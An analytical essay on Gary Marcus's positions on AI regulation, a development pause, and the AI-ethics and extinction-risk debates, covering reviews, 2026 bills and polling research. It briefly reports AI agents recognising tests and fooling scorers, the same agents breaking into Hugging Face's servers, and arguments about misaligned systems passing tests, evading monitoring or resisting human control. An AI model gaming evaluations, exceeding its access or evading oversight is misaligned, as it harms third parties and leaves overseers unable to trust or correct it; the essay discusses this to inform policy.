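Michael Rosen, a lawyer and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, reviewed Marcus's book for the Washington Free Beacon in *AI in the Crosshairs*. He thinks Marcus blames the technology for correctable human mistakes, such as the guardrails that led Google's Gemini to draw black American founding fathers. He would rather have industry associations with both large and small members set standards than have a government impose one rule on everybody. He argues that big companies want regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out.

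The people who write industry standards have the advantage of knowing the products and being able to revise the rules quickly. Marcus prefers an agency to Congress for the same reasons, but his reply to industry standards in the book is that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". He cites the Data & Trust Alliance, which more than 20 large companies sponsor. He thought its scheme for labelling data protected companies more than consumers. He wrote that such a label for GPT-4 would be about as informative as one on a Boeing 787 that gave the source of its parts as "various".

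One poor scheme does not prove that associations must fail. The more basic problem is that an association can expel a member but can't stop it from selling its product. Members also pay for the association, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Hawley's worry about capture thus applies to Rosen's solution at least as much as to Marcus's.

Marcus quotes Stuart Russell's observation that sandwich shops face far more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of them open anyway. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation always crushes small firms. But hygiene rules are cheap to follow, while drug approval, which Marcus took as his model, is slow and expensive. Requiring approval only for widely deployed systems would meet much of Rosen's concern.

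Jeremy Ray Jewell objects from the other political direction. In *Book Commentary*, a review for The Arts Fuse, he argues that Marcus's rules would end up "further disenfranchising the masses". He says ordinary people have got used to pirated media, open-source software and free services that take their data, and that for many these are small compensations for having little power. In his view, stricter rules on intellectual property would mostly help the few who already own a lot of it. He also thinks the public cares too little about AI for moral appeals to work, and expects the powerful to shape whatever regulation results.

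The book has a partial answer. Marcus wants companies to pay individual artists and writers, and he agrees that technology companies have too much influence over policy. But the difficulty remains, because if every developer has to license its data, the richest developers can best afford it, and much of the money may go to publishers and record companies. Jewell's objection is much weaker against audits or liability, which could help someone a hiring program had unfairly rejected. His claim about apathy is also out of date. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll that found voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

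### Against a ban, for a pause

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a summary that Marcus quotes, it would pause all AI development in the United States, ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and send violators to prison for 20 years. Marcus opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He thought a permanent, one-country ban on research was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thought its sponsors underestimated how hard it is to measure whether a machine has matched people, and neglected present harms in favor of hypothetical ones.

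He was open to a temporary pause, though, perhaps one lasting years. He also endorsed a rule worded by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers go on making narrow tools and systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee those systems. If no developer can show this, the rule works much like a ban, except that a developer could end it by meeting the standard, without waiting for another act of Congress.

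Six days later, in his case for a boycott, Marcus went further and wrote that the time for a pause had come. He was reacting partly to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had said that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade and that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marcus worries less about extinction than about catastrophe, but he agreed that nobody had a plan.

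The pause would cover "incorrigible AI", which for Marcus includes any AI that people cannot trust. AI safety researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for a system that doesn't let people correct it or switch it off. By Marcus's definition, a chatbot that invents facts is incorrigible even if it stops on command. His definition seems to cover every LLM now on sale, since he calls them "never trustworthy".

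Marcus wants companies to stop "building (or at least deploying)" such systems and to stop giving them access to the internet. Which of these a government chooses matters a great deal, because a halt to deployment regulates current products, whereas a halt to building limits frontier research. Only the internet restriction deals directly with access, which was central to the 2023 argument, and it could apply in the laboratory as well as to products. With Aguirre's wording, though, Marcus has accepted a limit on frontier development. He presents it as separate from the regulation of more immediate risks, so his programme now includes both.

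He leaned towards a boycott because he had lost faith in the government. In 2023 the senators had seemed eager to act, but Congress had not voted on anything substantial since. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Marcus also thought the White House was too close to OpenAI to take serious action. This is much like the capture Hawley had warned him about, and it is a problem for Marcus's proposed agency too, because the president would presumably appoint its head.

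Marcus's book had already suggested a boycott, but of companies that did not pay artists and writers. The new boycott, which he calls a last resort, is meant to force the laboratories to slow down. A large enough boycott would cut their income, as he hopes, but criminals wouldn't join it and investors could keep paying for research.

The remaining objection is that America would fall behind China. Marcus answers that it is time to make a deal, but as with the international cooperation he proposed in 2023, he offers no way to enforce it. In his book he mocked the warning that China would "get to GPT-5 first" as a Silicon Valley trope, yet he now objects to the Sanders–Casar bill partly because America would fall behind. An American pause would carry some of the same risk until there was a deal, although a temporary pause would presumably set America back less than a permanent ban.

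### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three more serious bills to consider. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require testing of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and leaves testing to independent organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on outside testers but requires approval before release, which makes it the closest to Marcus's FDA model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so it combines regulation and liability as Marcus wants.

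The SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test models before a company used them internally, so it covers a danger that a deployment rule misses. Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let them forbid fully automated AI research. This is close to what Marcus now asks for, but most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months. All three bills focus on advanced models, so they would do little about unpaid artists or biased hiring software.

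### Is present AI a dress rehearsal?

Marcus's description of current models as a dress rehearsal implies that governing them would prepare society for stronger ones. Much of the regulatory system would carry over. An agency that already has technical staff, access to laboratories and the power to stop a release would be far better prepared than one Congress created during an emergency. Incident reports would show which safeguards fail in practice.

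The standards may carry over less well. Suppose a regulator approves any agent that completes 99.9% of its tasks and almost never contradicts itself. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal could pass, especially if the tasks give it no reason to reveal that goal. Regulators who succeed with current AI might also relax after years of falling error rates, just as systems become able to do more damage.

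The clinical trial is also a poor model for this problem because a capable AI system, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and try to fool the scorer, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A regulator would need surprise inspections and checks during ordinary use as well as an examination before release.

Under Aguirre's wording, developers would have to demonstrate alignment and control as well as reliability. Nobody yet knows how to do that with high assurance, but regulators could start with rules that help people detect when an AI has a wrong goal. Marcus criticizes the White House partly for allowing GPT-6 Astra even though the model "reduces monitorability", which means people find it harder to follow what the model is doing. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned why the agents had acted as they did largely by reading the agents' written reasoning. A rule that kept such reasoning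 readable would be useful with today's agents and more useful with stronger ones, provided that the reasoning remained an accurate guide to what they did.

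## Where does he stand between the AI-ethics and x-risk camps?

Two groups of researchers who often disagree can both find something to like in Marcus's argument. The AI-ethics camp focuses first on present harms such as bias, exploited labour, surveillance and corporate power. The existential-risk (x-risk) camp worries most that advanced AI will escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. The labels are rough, and some people fit both.

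### What he shares with the ethics critics

Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) lists typical complaints from the ethics camp, including racist policing, hiring software that marks down women's résumés, and low pay for contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. Marcus names two of the critics it mentions, Safiya Umoja Noble and Meredith Broussard, as fellow sceptics in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, where he also counts covert racism and discrimination in jobs, insurance and housing among the dangers of LLMs. He shares the camp's anger about companies that use artists' work without paying, and its distrust of corporate power. In 2023 he told Jammot that the big companies "are not necessarily interested in the rest of us". He gives less prominence to low-paid data work, which is missing from both his list of dangers in *Hard-forked!*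 and his October 2026 list of harms, though it would fit easily with the rest.

He and some of these critics disagreed about the pause letter. A few days after it appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a joint reply. Their 2021 paper, "Stochastic Parrots", had warned about the biases and costs of ever larger language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling AI-made media. But they thought its talk of powerful digital minds was fearmongering that drew attention away from companies already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and labour.

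Marcus wanted most of those rules too, so the dispute was largely about whether the letter's warnings would help to get them. He thought a broad alarm would slow the companies down, whereas Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors thought it would advertise the companies' products. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that Gebru has also questioned the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. Marcus similarly asked the developers who were warning about extinction that spring, "why are you working on this at all?"

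### The extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and other company leaders signed it, as did many scientists. Marcus did not sign it, although he had signed the pause letter two months earlier.

He gave Jammot an example of what worried him more. Somebody uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the two countries escalate to nuclear war. That fills in some steps missing from his March post, although he still didn't explain why two governments would go to war over a market crash. "Extinction? I don't know," he added.

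Marcus objected more to the word "extinction" than to the x-risk camp's alarm. He agrees with that camp that developers have poor control over their systems and no plan for controlling much stronger ones, and he now supports a pause. In September 2026 he endorsed one proposal on condition that its drafters replace "existential" with "catastrophic".

### Could AI kill everyone?

In a Times Literary Supplement review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Marcus argued that humans are too widespread, genetically diverse and resilient for machines to wipe them out. If machines tried to take over, he argued, people would fight back and suffer casualties, but some would survive. He still saw some value in the book. The physicist Max Tegmark had called it the most important book of the decade, while the New York Times had likened it to Scientology. Marcus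 wrote "Don't panic. Don't dismiss" in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, placing the truth somewhere between those two views.

A year later he restated the objection in his post on Anderson Cooper, the CNN presenter. He argues that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every last person. He says he has never seen anyone in the x-risk camp explain this well, and that its members know nothing about how wars work.

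Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for details by comparing humanity facing a superintelligence to an amateur playing a top chess program. The amateur can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it, and they think humanity would be in the same position. They also think the machines could kill people by using the planet's resources for something else, without hating them or waging a conventional war. Swoboda and colleagues reply more generally that a superintelligence could probably anticipate and counter human resistance. It would be better than people at both planning and persuasion, so it might keep them from uniting against it.

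This reply seriously weakens the point about geography. Living far apart protects people from a disaster that doesn't look for survivors, such as a volcanic eruption, but an intelligent opponent could keep looking. Genetic diversity helps more, though it also has limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI released three pathogens and each independently spared a random 1% of people. Only one person in a million would survive all three, or about 8,000 out of 8 billion. Marcus would be right that humanity would survive, but so few people would be left that this is a poor reason not to worry.

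The chess comparison is also imperfect, because chess players start with the same pieces, whereas humans start with the power stations, factories and armies. Even a superb player can lose after giving up enough pieces. The dispute therefore depends on whether enough intelligence would let a machine acquire the access it lacked. OpenAI's agents gained access to another company's servers in July 2026, but that is far less than control of the world's factories.

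Marcus's example also fits awkwardly with his faith in human resilience. In 2023 he wrote that a fool with the nuclear codes "could destroy the world". He may have meant only that civilisation would collapse, but a superintelligence with the same codes could presumably do at least as much damage as the fool.

### "p(doom)" and "p(dystopia)"

Marcus summarises his position as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". In AI, "p(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The publicity for a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), put Marcus's figure below 1% and Shapira's at about 50%. Marcus adds "dystopia", and his examples of it are pathogens and wars, which he also cited in 2023, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. These are closer to catastrophes than to the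 lasting bad society that "dystopia" usually means.

The summary is consistent because the two probabilities are for different events. However, a low p(doom) is little reason to stop worrying. A 0.5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. Marcus could answer that nobody knows whether the right figure is 0.5% or a millionth of that. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall similarly complains that AI researchers put numbers on events they have no framework for estimating. The same objection applies to a high p(dystopia), for which Marcus gives no figure, deadline or method.

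People who quote these figures may also be referring to different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could easily cover the catastrophes that Marcus fears.

Marcus's distance from the x-risk camp also depends on how existential risk is defined. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, so a collapse or dystopia from which people could never recover would count even if humanity survived. By that definition, Marcus may be closer to the camp than he sounds. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to restrict the term to extinction because most of the public argument is about extinction. Marcus is furthest from the camp on this narrower definition.

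### From "wrong risks" to "Doomers"

In his 2023 post, Marcus called for "all hands on deck" and wrote that it "isn't helping anybody" to criticise people for focusing on the "wrong risks". By September 2026, he was often making that criticism himself.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger then posted in agreement. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's words as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Marshall noticed that left-leaning critics of AI tended to dismiss the warnings at once. Marcus instead defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought that many people at the companies probably did hold these beliefs, though he allowed that some of the warnings might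 be marketing.

But Marcus was scathing about the effects of "Doomer" talk. He argued that a decade of it had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" with every new warning. He added that none of the safety work the Doomers funded had produced a working solution to the core problem. He listed the pause letter, which he had signed, among their publicity successes.

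Marcus's 2023 and 2026 positions are partly compatible, since someone can think that extinction is a proper subject for research and also that loud warnings about it have backfired. His 2023 remark was about which dangers people choose to work on, and his 2026 complaint is mostly about what their publicity achieved. His descriptions of the scenarios themselves are harder to reconcile. In 2023 he applied Hinton's phrase "not inconceivable" to some of Yudkowsky's scenarios, but the subtitle of his 2026 post calls them "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He went from saying there were plenty of risks to work on to telling people they needn't worry about one of them, even though AI became far more capable in between.

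His complaint about the companies is partly true. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for starting them, so fear of dangerous AI helped create two of the firms now racing to build it. It is much less clear that each new warning brings in more money. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Warnings can also cost a company money, and Hubinger's warning was one of Marcus's reasons for calling a boycott.

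### Does extinction talk distract people?

Many critics in the ethics camp make a related claim, usually called the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from present harms. The editors of Nature gave a well-known version in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and that people should discuss "actual risks" instead.

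Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives change what people worry about. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

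Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table gives the estimated effects of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, which was large because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
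|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, though in the third experiment this effect was not significant on a ten-point version of the question. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the third experiment, where participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

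This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, which stories about extinction use up. But the experiments measured opinions after five headlines, and years of coverage could have a different effect. They also can't show what happens when editors and politicians have to choose which risks to focus on. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has less room for biased hiring software, even if its readers remain just as worried about bias. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the results leave open the effects on public agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

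Swoboda and colleagues consider some of those effects by breaking the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

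They find little support for most of this. Executives in many industries dominate policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown. They also reject the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum and a rule that addresses present harms may reduce future ones. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning biased training data, for example, may do nothing about extinction. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so readers may want to examine the paper's judgements about causes with some care.

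Much of their political evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. The three main AI bills of late 2026 focus on advanced models, which looks more like what the ethics critics feared. But extinction talk is only one possible reason for that focus, since members of Congress had also just seen a company's agents break into Hugging Face. The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about public opinion but unsettled as a claim about legislation and money.

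### Two other ways to connect present and future

Some researchers think it is a mistake to choose between present and future risks because present risks contribute to future ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could lead the countries involved to build or use weapons that would.

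They trace several such routes from AI that already existed in 2022. Recommendation systems on social media can spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions, which makes it harder for governments and the public to deal with a pandemic. Competition over AI can raise tension between nuclear powers. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Developers competing with each other might also neglect safety, and those habits might persist until somebody builds AGI.

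Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument that current AI could contribute to existential risk is the most natural way to develop Marcus's remark that AI may worsen other dangers. It also gives the two camps a reason to cooperate, since the surveillance and disinformation that the ethics camp opposes become part of the x-risk camp's problem. However, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that the routes from current AI to existential risk are plausible without estimating how much risk they add. They also deliberately say little about AI's benefits. There is little evidence that AI-made falsehoods have changed elections, which is a reason for caution about the routes that depend on disinformation.

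Narayanan and Kapoor offer a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because businesses need time to develop and adopt new uses. They find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and don't think keeping control of AI requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right, slower problems such as inequality, entrenched bias and concentrated power deserve more attention than catastrophes.

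Marcus and *AI as Normal Technology* both rely on resilience, but he treats it as a fact about the human species, while the paper calls for governments to build it so that society can absorb shocks. The paper warns that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A pause lasting years would presumably count as drastic. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we’re on track", whereas Marcus sees no sign that anyone has them under control.

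The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay from the x-risk side. It argues that advanced AI could spread quickly, that superintelligence is a meaningful possibility, and that controlling AI without aligning it would not be enough. The speed of progress in 2026 supports these critics on capabilities, but progress in a laboratory doesn't show that hospitals or factories will adopt the results quickly. The July attack is more ambiguous evidence. A developer lost control of its agents, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary, competent security would have contained them.

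### Newton's two camps

The technology journalist Casey Newton proposed a different division in an essay on the "phony comforts" of AI scepticism, between people who thought that AI "is fake and sucks" and people who thought it was "real and dangerous". Newton associated Marcus with the view that LLMs were a Silicon Valley folly that would soon collapse, as the prices of the digital collectibles known as NFTs had.

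Marcus protested that this was not his view. He thought LLMs were overrated but useful for some purposes, and that AGI would come, though not soon. He also rejected the division because, as he had argued in 2023, a stupid AI can be dangerous. For example, an AI that makes things up could end up choosing targets for weapons.

Newton had better reason to doubt Marcus's forecasts. Marcus was then confidently predicting that LLMs would soon stop improving much, and he was wrong. But he also wrote that even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason enough to prepare immediately, and that the world needed a global treaty, which might take a decade to negotiate.

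Newton acknowledged that Marcus doesn't quite say AI is fake, but complained that his arguments are "extremely useful" to people who do. Marcus called this disgraceful, since he rejected that view and was being held responsible for it because other people might take comfort in his arguments. Yet in 2026 he made much the same kind of complaint about the Doomers, blaming them for enriching companies that many of them want to stop.
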